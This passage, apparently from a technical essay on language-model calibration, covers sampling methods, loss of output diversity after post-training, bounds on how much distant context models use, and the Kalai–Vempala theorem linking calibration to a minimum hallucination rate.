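The typical set explains why maximizing probability fails, but not why ordinary sampling does. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary sampling already produces text that is typical of the model. When that text is incoherent, the problem is the model's distribution. Their method keeps the tokens whose negative log-probability is closest to the entropy of the next token, adding tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. This can remove even the most probable token. In the siege example, a threshold of 30 percent would keep "weeks" and "months" but drop "days". In their story experiment, average human ratings ranged only from 4.09 to 4.15 across all the sampling methods, with standard errors of 0.02,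 so the ratings give little reason to prefer their method.

### The price in log loss

Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature of base models from 1.0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05, and also tested each model's instruction-tuned version. Lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised log loss. The temperature at which the two were equal was similar for small and large models, as expected if they drift at similar rates.

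Lowering the temperature raises log loss because a base model predicts the next token best at a temperature near 1. Suppose people continue the siege sentence with each token exactly as often as the model predicts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 then raises log loss by 0.02 nats, and lowering it from 1 to 0.8 raises it by 0.07. Entropy falls by much more, from 1.71 nats to 1.20 at a temperature of 0.8. The first part of the entropy reduction adds the least log loss because log loss is almost flat near its minimum.

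Instruction tuning also generally lowered entropy and raised log loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. In the Qwen2.5 family, both changes were greater in larger models, but this pattern did not hold in every family. For Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase the calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect that the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was misconfigured, so the Llama 3 results are weak evidence either way.

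Text with too little entropy can still be well written. One of the lowest-entropy excerpts that Cao and colleagues print is a fluent summary of an episode of *The Office*. They describe low-entropy text as either repetitive or copied word for word from the training data, and this excerpt appears to be copied.

### What log loss misses

Cao and colleagues measure diversity with log loss because it rises whenever a model gives too little probability to something people write. Log loss therefore measures how well a model covers human text, not how varied its output is. In the toy language of red, blue and green, the uniform model writes the most varied text of the four models but has the worst log loss.

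Log loss also can't compare truncation methods, because the loss becomes infinite if a method excludes even one token in a human text. With standard settings, this would happen in almost any passage of ordinary length. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured the share of human tokens that each method excludes, which is a more useful comparison.

Conversely, an almost complete collapse can raise log loss only slightly. Suppose half of human stories end happily and half sadly, while a model gives 999 of every 1,000 stories a happy ending but is otherwise perfect. Its log loss is about 2.8 nats per story higher than a perfect model's, or less than 0.003 nats per token if the stories are 1,000 tokens long.

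A higher log loss after instruction tuning may also reflect a change of style. A tuned model that writes more polished prose than Reddit users will predict their stories worse, even if its own stories are just as varied. To show that its range has narrowed, researchers would need to compare many of its outputs.

### Narrower output after post-training

Yang and colleagues found that post-training leaves a model with fewer likely next tokens, which suggests that the range does narrow. Hu and colleagues review several studies that compared whole outputs. On NoveltyBench, a test of how many distinct and novel responses a model can give, leading models produced significantly fewer than human writers. Each stage of post-training, from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization, reduced diversity further. This comparison between stages is better evidence about post-training than the comparison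 with people, since a base model might also produce less varied text than people do.

The range of opinions models express narrows as well. According to Hu and colleagues, instruction tuning makes models better at predicting consensus views but worse at representing disagreement. Models can give nearly the same response every time they are asked a survey question about politics or morality.

Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of ways a model tries to solve a problem. Hu and colleagues report that standard methods suppress unlikely tokens at points where the reasoning could change direction. Fine-tuning can then raise accuracy on a single attempt while making the model less likely to find the answer at least once in many attempts. For example, a model that solves each of 100 problems with a probability of 30 percent will solve about 97 of them at least once in ten attempts. If training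 makes it solve 60 problems every time and the other 40 never, it doubles its single-attempt score but still solves only 60 in ten attempts.

Post-trained models also have trouble sampling from a distribution on request. A model told that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time can repeat the figure but fail to produce heads at that rate. In other examples that Hu and colleagues cite, Llama-2-13B-chat put over 60 percent of its probability on 5 when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and Mistral-7B-Instruct chose the name Avery 40 times as often as its frequency in the US population would imply. Both models date from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

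Raising the temperature can restore variety, but it can also bring back incoherence. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Between 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, while the others lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy because they more often ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Post-training also affects this fragility, since Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B, which is built on the same base model.

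On the fragile models, every truncation method improved accuracy at a temperature of 1.3, and the best one brought accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. On the models that held their accuracy, La Rosa found no improvement from truncation at 0.7 or 1.0. But each test had only 50 questions, so gains of up to 9 points can't be ruled out.

More training may be a better remedy because it can change the spread of answers to some prompts without making every token more random. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning can correct both too little variety and too much. Hu and colleagues also suggest rewarding sets of varied answers, or merging a post-trained model with its base model.

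### Is narrow output a form of miscalibration?

Hu and colleagues argue that it is. Their framework compares the distribution a model produces with the one it should match. In *probabilistic* miscalibration, samples fail to match a distribution given in the prompt, as with the coin. In *distributional* miscalibration, outputs cover too little of the range of valid responses, as with stories and opinions. *Semantic* miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and correctness. In *metacognitive* miscalibration, a model misjudges its own abilities, so it may answer from memory when it should look something up.

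The framework helps reveal hidden disagreements about the target, but it works best when the target is clear, as with a coin that should land heads 70 percent of the time. For stories, the target could be everything people write, only the good stories, or what a particular reader would enjoy. A model can be narrow by the first standard and well calibrated by the third, so calling its output miscalibrated doesn't settle which standard to use.

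Hu and colleagues conclude that base models are often well calibrated and that developers need to "stop destroying" this property. Their advice is reasonable for confidence in answers, but they overlook the drift. Returning to a base model's probabilities would restore its range, but also its tendency to become incoherent over long texts. They also cite Cao and colleagues' measurements as evidence that larger models are no better calibrated, which is roughly true for prose but not for code.

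### When people want the narrower output

There is a good case for accepting some of this loss, because someone who asks a factual question usually wants the best answer, not a random draw from everything people might say. If a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 70 percent, it will be wrong 30 percent of the time if it samples in proportion to its probabilities, but right every time if it always chooses the most probable answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this objection and cite user studies in which people often preferred confident, direct responses.

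They reply that a developer still needs calibrated confidence to decide when one answer is enough, and that how much uncertainty to show users is a separate decision. This reply is strong for factual questions but less convincing for stories, since a reader who asks for one story sees only one and may just want a good one. Hewitt and colleagues make a related argument for truncation, that a model has to give poor text some probability to predict everything people write but doesn't have to write poor text.

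A narrow range of outputs is a problem mainly when people use many outputs together. One couple who ask for a baby name may be happy with Avery, but thousands of couples would get the same suggestion. Repeated attempts at a hard problem help less if they all follow the same approach. Hu and colleagues also warn that training new models on narrow machine-written text can make their output narrower still.

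## How much earlier text does a model use, and what does calibration reveal about it?

A model can use a character's name from ten pages back only if its predictions depend on distant text. Lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution can keep a story free of gibberish, but neither makes the model use that earlier text. Braverman and colleagues found a way to set an upper limit on this dependence with the same kind of single-parameter calibration that corrects drift.

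### Memory as mutual information

They define a model's memory at gap $\tau$ as the mutual information between its next token and everything more than $\tau$ tokens back, given the last $\tau$ tokens:

$$I_\tau=H(\hat W_t\mid W_{t-\tau},\dots,W_{t-1})-H(\hat W_t\mid W_{<t})$$

Here $W$ is human text and $\hat W_t$ is the token the model draws after it. The first term is the uncertainty about the model's choice for someone who sees only the last $\tau$ tokens, and the second is the uncertainty for someone who sees the whole text. Genzel and Charniak used the same quantity in their argument about entropy rates, but for the human writer's next word instead of the model's.

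Suppose a letter opens with one of 100 equally common names and repeats it in the last line. Given only the last few words before it, the repeated name has an entropy of $\log 100\approx 4.6$ nats. A model that uses the opening perfectly has zero entropy there given the full letter, so its memory at that token is 4.6 nats. If only one token in 500 depends on distant text in this way, the average memory is 0.009 nats per token.

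The second term is easy to calculate from the model's probabilities. The first is hard because it requires averaging the model's predictions over all the texts that could precede the same $\tau$ tokens. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{20}$ sequences of five words, and most of the sequences that appear in a collection of documents appear only once. Running the model on only the last five words doesn't give the average either, because the model then predicts as if the document began with those words.

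### A bound from calibration

Braverman and colleagues avoid the average by training a second model, $s$, that sees only the last $\tau$ tokens. They combine it with the full model $q$:

$$q_\alpha(w_t\mid w_{<t})\propto q(w_t\mid w_{<t})\;s(w_t\mid w_{t-\tau},\dots,w_{t-1})^{\alpha}$$

They fit $\alpha$ by minimizing log loss and treat the result as the new full model, which is then calibrated to $s$. As in the correction for drift, the fit makes an average the same for human and model choices:

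$$\mathbb{E}_{w_t\sim p}\left[-\log s\right]=\mathbb{E}_{w_t\sim q}\left[-\log s\right]$$

where the preceding text is human on both sides. The left side is the short-memory model's log loss on human text, $L(p,s)$. The right side is its log loss when it predicts the full model's choices. No predictor that sees only the last $\tau$ tokens can have a log loss below the entropy of those choices given the same tokens, so $H(\hat W_t\mid W_{t-\tau},\dots,W_{t-1})\le L(p,s)$. Subtracting the full model's entropy from both sides gives the bound:

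$$I_\tau\le L(p,s)-H(\hat W_t\mid W_{<t})$$

Both terms on the right are easy to estimate.

The bound can fail without calibration. In the toy language of red, blue and green, words are independent, so the best short-memory model has a log loss of 0.922 bits. A full model could count the reds more than $\tau$ words back, divide by three and predict a color with near certainty according to the remainder. Its predictions would be poor, but they would depend entirely on distant text, so its memory would be about $\log_2 3\approx 1.585$ bits, above the formula's limit of 0.922. The full model would not be calibrated, because the short-memory model's log loss is 0.922 bits on human words but about 2.32 on the full model's words.

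### The figures for one LSTM

Braverman and colleagues applied the bound to their LSTM, which was trained on the Penn Treebank and has a perplexity of 58.3 on human text. They trained short-memory models with the same architecture by resetting the internal state after every $\tau$ words. The last column below is the short-memory model's log loss minus the bound. All figures except perplexity are in nats.

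| Gap $\tau$ | Log loss of short-memory model | Its perplexity | Upper bound on memory | Implied entropy of full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.814 | 123 | 0.618 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 4.526 | 92 | 0.423 | 4.10 |
| 15 | 4.417 | 83 | 0.268 | 4.15 |
| 20 | 4.335 | 76 | 0.249 | 4.09 |
| 25 | 4.278 | 72 | 0.227 | 4.05 |
| 30 | 4.241 | 69 | 0.214 | 4.03 |

On average, words more than five back reduce the LSTM's effective number of choices by at most 46 percent, and words more than 30 back reduce it by at most 19 percent. The true figures could be much lower, and an upper bound can't show that the model uses distant text at all. The downward trend isn't informative by itself, because memory can't increase with distance.

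The bound is probably loose. The state was reset every $\tau$ words, so most training predictions had fewer than $\tau$ words of context, and the short-memory models were probably worse than the best possible ones. The figures also seem noisy. The full model's entropy varies by 0.17 nats across rows, though it should barely change because the fitted $\alpha$ is always within 0.024 of zero. Calibration doesn't explain the decline in entropy, because $\alpha$ is most negative at $\tau=30$, which should flatten the model's distribution and raise its entropy. An error of 0.17 nats is comparable to the bound at the longest gaps.

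A small LSTM from 2019 is also poor evidence about current models. An LSTM compresses all earlier text into a state of fixed size, whereas a standard transformer can access every token in its context window. The method would also work for a transformer if someone trained the short-memory models to go with it.

### Why a short memory can predict well

A model may not lose much by having little memory. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that a predictor that sees only a short window does well on average whenever the past and future of a sequence share limited information. If they share $I$ nats, the best predictor limited to the last $\ell$ tokens has an average KL divergence of at most $I/\ell$ from the best predictor that sees the entire past.

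The proof is short for a source whose statistics don't change with position. Let $m_k$ be the memory of the source itself at gap $k$, which is also the extra log loss of the best predictor that sees only the last $k$ tokens. The past provides $m_0$ nats about the first future token, another $m_1$ about the second once the first is known, and so on. Adding these up gives all the information that the past provides about the future:

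$$I=m_0+m_1+m_2+\cdots$$

Since $m_k$ never increases with $k$, the first $\ell$ terms are each at least $m_\ell$, so $\ell\, m_\ell\le I$, which proves the result. Sharan and colleagues cover changing sources with a similar calculation over blocks of $\ell$ tokens. Intuitively, a token that the full predictor predicts better than the short-window predictor carries information about the distant past. Once that token is inside the window, its information helps with later predictions, and the total amount of such information is at most $I$ nats.

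A hidden Markov model illustrates the theorem. It moves among $n$ hidden states and emits a symbol that depends on the current state. The state contains everything the past can reveal about the future, so $I$ is at most $\log n$. Suppose the model has 1,024 states and cycles forever through a fixed string of 1,024 random bits. Then $I$ is at most 10 bits, so a window of 100 symbols keeps the average error to at most 0.1 bits per symbol. In practice a window of 20 is enough, even though the pattern takes 1,024 steps to repeat. Someone who knows the string can find their place in it from the last 20 symbols, because a typical 20-bit stretch has only about a 0.1 percent chance of appearing elsewhere in the string.

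Learning such a predictor can take a lot of data or computation. The simplest method counts what follows each possible context, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{47}$ contexts of ten tokens. For a hidden Markov model with $n$ hidden states and an alphabet of $d$ symbols, this method needs an amount of data on the order of $d^{c\log n/\varepsilon}$, for some constant $c$, to reach an average error of $\varepsilon$. With unlimited computation, far less data would be enough, because the source has only about $n^2+nd$ parameters. But Sharan and colleagues proved that for some of these sources every efficient algorithm needs exponentially more data. Their proof assumes that it is hard to distinguish random logic puzzles from puzzles with a hidden solution.

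### What a low average error can miss

Another source from the same paper shows that a predictor can have a good average and still miss the only pattern in a sequence. The source emits a long run of random bits, copies the first few, and starts again. If it emits 990 random bits and then copies 10, a predictor with a window of 500 can never see the original of a copied bit. It loses an avoidable 1 bit on each of the 10 copied bits, which averages only 0.01 bits per symbol over the 1,000 symbols.

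Sharan and colleagues therefore suggest reading their theorem as evidence against using average prediction error to judge models on tasks such as storytelling, where no short passage contains the narrative's message. They mention *Sunspring*, a short film scripted by an LSTM, in which most lines make sense individually but there is no overall plot. They propose testing predictors only at selected positions, so that a model can't score well just by getting the easy tokens right.

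Trigram models, which are calibrated token by token, show the same problem in ordinary sentences. If "her" follows "out of" 5 percent of the time in the training data, the model assigns it a probability of 5 percent. With enough data, that probability also matches how often "her" follows "out of" in new text.

Kalai and colleagues test such a model on two openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The only valid responses are "her mind" for the first and "his mind" for the second. A trigram model sees "out of" in both cases, so it writes "her mind" with the same probability $a$ after either opening. Even if it never writes anything else, it is wrong with probability $1-a$ after the first opening and $a$ after the second. If the two are equally common, the error rate is

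$$\frac{(1-a)+a}{2}=\frac12$$

no matter what $a$ is. (Kalai and colleagues derive this from a general link between classification errors and generation errors.) With $a=\frac12$, the model is perfectly calibrated, since "her" does follow half the time. Compared with a model that gets every pronoun right, its log loss is higher by $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats on one word of a ten-word sentence. That is 0.07 nats per word and raises perplexity by about 7 percent, though half of the sentences are wrong.

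A longer window would fix these two sentences, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the amount of data n-gram models need grows exponentially with the window's length. Neural networks can in principle avoid this exponential growth because they don't treat every context separately. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that for sufficiently large recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, minimizing log loss also removes errors that span many tokens.

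Cao and Vempala's proof uses tests that take a human-written opening and the next $k$ tokens and output yes or no. A test for mismatched pronouns would easily distinguish the trigram model's text from human text. If a test outputs yes more often for the model's continuations than for human ones, by a margin of $a$, then making the flagged continuations less likely lowers log loss by at least $a^2/4k$ nats per token. So if a model's loss can't be lowered by this much, the margin must be smaller than $a$. The trigram model fails the pronoun test because the corrected version is no longer a trigram model. A slightly larger recurrent network can include the correction, so Cao and Vempala train increasingly large networks until the loss nearly stops falling.

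The guarantee covers every test up to a chosen size, and the network it requires doesn't grow with the length of the document. But the bound on the network's running time is exponential in $k$, so the guarantee doesn't show that a practical network would pass. The guaranteed improvement from fixing an error can also be tiny, such as 0.00025 nats per token for a test with $k=10$ and a margin of 10 percentage points. Since the tests start from human-written openings, passing them doesn't rule out drift over texts much longer than $k$ tokens.

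### How log loss falls with context length

Measurements on current models suggest that distant text still improves their predictions, but only slightly. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts and concluded that the benefit of context levels off at around 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the test with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web pages, log loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. It fell similarly on Wikipedia articles but seemed to level off on poetry.

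About half of the decline in average entropy occurs because more tokens become almost certain as the context grows, and the rest comes from a small shift across the other tokens. In three of the four models, the average entropy after long human passages closely matches the log loss. If such a model is also calibrated to its own short-context predictions, Braverman and colleagues' bound on memory equals the reduction in log loss from distant text. The slow decline therefore implies a small average memory at long gaps.

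The web-page curve may overstate the effect of context, because each sample begins within 100 characters of the start of a page. Predictions with more context therefore also come later in the page, where the text may be easier to predict for other reasons. This problem is smaller for Wikipedia, since the researchers cut long articles into several samples.

They also found long-range structure without using a model. On web pages, characters thousands of positions apart share a little information. But correlations between pairs don't measure how much earlier text a predictor must remember. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, give the example of a text that repeats one random word forever. Any two words in it are perfectly correlated, but a predictor needs only the last word.

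Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated how quickly the benefit of context declines. They trained small models from scratch and fitted the entropy of the next token, given the last $n$ tokens, to

$$H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The left side is the extra uncertainty caused by seeing only $n$ tokens. They found $\gamma=0.325$ for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and $\gamma=0.265$ for Wikipedia articles. Halving the extra uncertainty therefore takes about 8 times as much context for the stories and 14 times for the articles.

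How much of this context a model can use depends on how much data it was trained on. The correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and detecting a correlation half as strong takes four times as much data. This fits Scheibner and colleagues' observation that a model's loss at short context lengths levels off early in training, while its loss at long ones keeps falling. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the size of the training set determines an optimal context length.

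The fitted curves are also relevant to the premise of the short-memory theorem. They make the memory $m_n$ from the proof, which equals $H_n-H_\infty$, proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the sum of these terms has no limit, and the information that past and future share would grow as $n^{1-\gamma}$, or about $n^{0.735}$ for Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues measured this growth more directly, using Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the information shared by the two halves of a passage. In Wikipedia and in books published before 1919, it followed a power law over thousands of tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't justify one fixed window for texts of every length. With an exponent of 0.735, a text 100 times as long needs a window about 30 times as long for the same guarantee. However, these exponents come mostly from short contexts, and Scheibner and colleagues found that the decline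 at long distances is slower than short-range data would suggest.

The cause of the slow decline isn't clear. Scheibner and colleagues consider direct links between distant words, as well as a shared topic that a reader can identify more and more precisely. In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026), randomly generated grammars produce a similar dependence on context length, with each sequence having a hidden tree structure.

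Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's stored state must grow with the text, as it does in a transformer but not in a recurrent network. In their experiments on books, a 125-million-parameter transformer and the 130-million-parameter Mamba, whose state has a fixed size, predicted about equally well at first, but the transformer predicted better later in the text. Limited storage probably isn't the direct cause at this length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the 4,096 tokens in each sample take up about 64,000 bits, while a state of 100,000 16-bit numbers holds 1.6 million bits. Mamba may have room for the information but not have learned to store and retrieve it well.

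### Testing the tokens that need distant text

Most tokens need only nearby text, so average log loss reveals little about those that need more. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took tokens that three open models predicted correctly and confidently, and looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text that still gave the right answer. For 75 to 80 percent of them, the last 96 tokens were enough, even in documents of up to 7,000 tokens. This leaves out tokens that the models got wrong, which may include many that depend on distant text. The test also counted only whether the top choice was right. Many more tokens needed a long stretch when the probabilities had to be nearly the same as with the full context.

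They also developed a way to detect when distant text matters and raise the probabilities of the tokens it favors. The models answered questions about long documents better with this method than with ordinary top-p sampling. Some models therefore seem to extract information from distant text but give it too little weight.

An arithmetic experiment in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) shows that the average can be misleading. The experiment extended Llama-2-7B to 16,384 tokens with position interpolation, which rescales token positions to fit the range the model saw in training. Average perplexity fell from over 100 to 15.38, but perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 that random guessing among the ten digits would give.

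LongPPL puts Sharan and colleagues' suggestion into practice by computing perplexity only on tokens that need distant text. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a reference model predicts each token twice, once with the full context and once with only a nearby chunk. LongPPL keeps the tokens that the full context makes much easier to predict, except those that are still hard to predict with it. The result can be unstable when a document has fewer than ten such tokens, and LongPPL leaves out any token whose dependence on distant text the reference model fails to detect.

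*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that LongPPL tracks performance on long-context tasks well, while several studies found that ordinary perplexity does not. The survey also cites an exception in which researchers compared versions of Llama-2-7B that had been extended with different methods, and ordinary perplexity on long government reports did correlate with performance on long-context tasks. Ordinary perplexity may therefore be a reasonable guide when comparing versions of one model, but a poor one when comparing models that differ in how well they predict nearby text.

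## Must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

A model can stay coherent and make full use of the earlier text but still state falsehoods, because its training data leave out some facts. Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model with generative calibration has to make some facts up, even if everything it learned from was true. Their proof sets a lower bound on the hallucination rate, and this bound depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. They released the proof in 2023 and presented it in 2024 at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference.

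### Facts that nobody can work out

The proof concerns *arbitrary* facts, which can't be inferred from other facts. Reports of who ate what, when, where and why are the main example. Knowing what a million other people ate for lunch doesn't reveal whether Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich last Tuesday.

Kalai and Vempala made the setting easy for the model in most respects. Every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact. The documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, and the model writes without a prompt. Errors in the data and misleading questions therefore can't explain any falsehoods the model produces.

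Two further assumptions make the facts hard to guess. First, plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, since most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened. Second, given only the training data, all unseen reports are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in future documents.

Suppose a model trains on a million lunch reports. Another trillion possible reports don't appear in the data, and a million of them are true. Those million make up 20 percent of what the source will produce next. The model can't tell them from the false ones.

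### Calibrated to frequency, not to truth

Let $p(y)$ be the share of the source's documents that contain report $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the share of the model's own documents that contain it. To check generative calibration, put all reports with the same $q(y)$ into a group $B$ and average their true frequencies:

$$\bar p(y)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{y'\in B}p(y')$$

The model is calibrated if $q(y)=\bar p(y)$ for every report $y$, where $q(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ and $\bar p(y)$ is the average true frequency of all the reports it writes with that same probability. Suppose only four reports are possible, with true frequencies of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, so the last one is false. A model that has learned only the first report's frequency might write that report with a probability of 1/2 and each of the others with a probability of 1/6. The other three have an average frequency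 of 1/6, so the model is calibrated, but it writes the false report a sixth of the time.

Miscalibration is the total variation distance between $\bar p$ and $q$:

$$\text{Mis}=\frac12\sum_y\left|\bar p(y)-q(y)\right|$$

If the model raised the first report to 0.6 and lowered the others to 0.133 each, its miscalibration would be 0.1, and it would write the false report 13 percent of the time. The theorem also allows grouping reports with similar probabilities, as long as the grouping depends only on the model.

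This kind of calibration is separate from the model's confidence that a report is true. In the lunch example, a calibrated model can write each of the trillion unseen reports with a probability of $2\times10^{-13}$, which matches their average frequency because the million true ones average $2\times10^{-7}$ and the rest have a frequency of zero. If someone asked the same model whether one of these reports was true, it could correctly put the chance at one in a million. Its confidence would then also be calibrated, but it would still write unseen reports 20 percent of the time, and nearly all of them would be false.

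Some accounts of the theorem confuse the two properties. The review article *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* cites the theorem, then describes calibration as a match between a model's confidence in a statement and the chance that the statement is true. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) gives a similar informal explanation shortly before the correct formula, even though Kalai and Vempala reviewed the journal version. If calibration meant this, the theorem would be false, because a model whose confidence matched its accuracy could omit any statement to which it assigned low confidence.

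### Estimating what the training data lack

The 20 percent in the lunch example is the *missing mass*, the probability that the next fact drawn from the source never appeared in the training data. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

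To see why it works, suppose one training document is removed at random. The chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is exactly the singleton rate. Relative to the remaining documents, the removed one is like a new draw from the source, so the singleton rate equals, on average, the missing mass of a training set one document smaller. With a million documents, the two differ by less than 0.0074 with at least 99 percent probability.

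The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Kalai and colleagues blur this difference when they write that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. Suppose a training set gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 ten times each. Then 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, but the singleton rate is 200 out of 8,200, or 2.4 percent.

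A very large corpus can still have a high singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers try to remove duplicate documents, and that under many power laws the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant however large the sample. Minutes of public meetings, for example, contain many unremarkable facts that no one repeats elsewhere. For everyday facts, such as what someone ate for lunch, Kalai and Vempala imagine a singleton rate of about one half.

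### The floor and its proof

Let $\text{sr}$ be the singleton rate, $n$ the number of training documents and $e^{-s}$ the largest possible ratio of facts to falsehoods. Then, with a probability of at least $1-\eta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\text{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

With a million documents, a singleton rate of 0.20, one fact per million falsehoods and $\eta=0.01$, the third term is 0.0003 and the fourth is 0.0062. A perfectly calibrated model therefore hallucinates in at least 19 percent of its documents. For a model with a miscalibration of 0.15, the minimum is about 4 percent.

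The proof tracks how much probability the model gives to unseen reports, starting from the 0.20 that the source gives them. A calibrated model replaces true frequencies with group averages, which can move probability from unseen reports to seen ones in the same group. But the amount moved to each seen report is at most the average frequency of the unseen reports in its group. In the lunch example, there are at most a million seen reports, and an unseen report has an average frequency of $2\times10^{-13}$, so unseen reports lose an expected total of at most $2\times10^{-7}$. A calibrated model therefore writes unseen reports almost 20 percent of the time. A miscalibrated model's rate can be lower than this by at most its miscalibration.

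Some of those reports could be true by luck. Since all unseen reports are equally likely to be true, on average only about a millionth of the probability the model gives them goes to true reports, whichever ones it favors. A very lucky model could do better, which is why the bound can fail with probability $\eta$. Markov's inequality turns the averages into a guarantee but requires dividing them by $\eta$. The square-root term covers the error in estimating the missing mass from the singleton rate.

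The bound is useful only under the assumption that unseen reports have equal expected frequencies. If they are only equally likely to be true, the third term grows by a factor of $n$, reaching 300 in the example and making the bound useless. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, remove this dependence on $n$, but their lower bound divides the missing mass by roughly the number of facts. With a million facts, a missing mass of 0.20 guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least about $2\times10^{-7}$.

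Under the original assumptions, calibration alone cannot be used to prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs a random unseen report with probability equal to the singleton rate, and otherwise outputs a random report from its training data. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate. It is also a poor language model, because it gives a fact that appears once in the training data the same probability as a fact that appears a thousand times.

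Miao and Kearns studied how the hallucination rate varies with the singleton rate in bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each training set had 10,000 movie facts from IMDb, and each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a movie, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 percent by changing how often facts repeated. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with it, from about 0 to about 50 percent.

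If the theorem's assumptions hold, a model that hallucinates half the time when every fact is a singleton must have a miscalibration of about 0.5. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration increased with the singleton rate. Their result illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, since a proved inequality can fail only if an assumption does. But it also shows that the singleton rate alone can be a poor predictor of how much a model hallucinates, since here it was twice the hallucination rate.

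Applying the formula to a commercial chatbot would be much harder. Counting singletons requires access to the training data. Kalai and Vempala also acknowledge that generative calibration is computationally intractable to measure for many models, partly because one fact can be worded in so many ways.

### Writing is harder than judging

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover prompts or abstentions, and its bound is too weak for some ordinary facts, such as birthdays. Each correct birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, so with $\eta=0.01$ the third term is 0.82. Subtracting that from a singleton rate of 0.20 gives a negative lower bound.

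Kalai and colleagues closed these gaps in September 2025 with a different argument, in which the language model also acts as a classifier. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the source, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from $E$. The classifier labels a text as valid if the model's probability for it is above $1/|E|$. If it mislabels a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the test items (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in the model's own writing satisfies

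$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's texts and the share of the source's texts that are above the threshold.

The factor of two arises for both kinds of mistakes a classifier can make. When it accepts an error, that error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. When it rejects valid texts that make up a share $b$ of the source's texts, its error rate rises by $b/2$. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also gives a total probability of $b$ to texts below the threshold. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this can go to valid texts, since there are $|V|$ of them, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors, so the contribution to the model's error rate is again about twice as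 large.

The factor can't be larger than two in general. When a classifier can do no better than a coin flip, its error rate is one half, and a model's error rate can't exceed one.

This result covers any kind of error, not just errors about arbitrary facts. Suppose a fifth of the birthday questions are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The classifier is wrong half the time on average on those questions, so it mislabels at least 10 percent of the items overall. The model must then give a wrong date for about 20 percent of all questions, minus the small terms.

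### Prompts and abstentions

With prompts, $p$ and $q$ become probabilities of a response to a given question. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a fixed list, and that "I don't know" is also a valid response. Training examples sometimes answer a question and sometimes abstain. The singleton rate now counts the questions that the training data answer exactly once, as a share of all $N$ training examples. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

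$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$.

The proof relies on the training data being independent of the missing answers. One can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. The classifier is then wrong half the time on average, whatever labels it gives to the possible answers.

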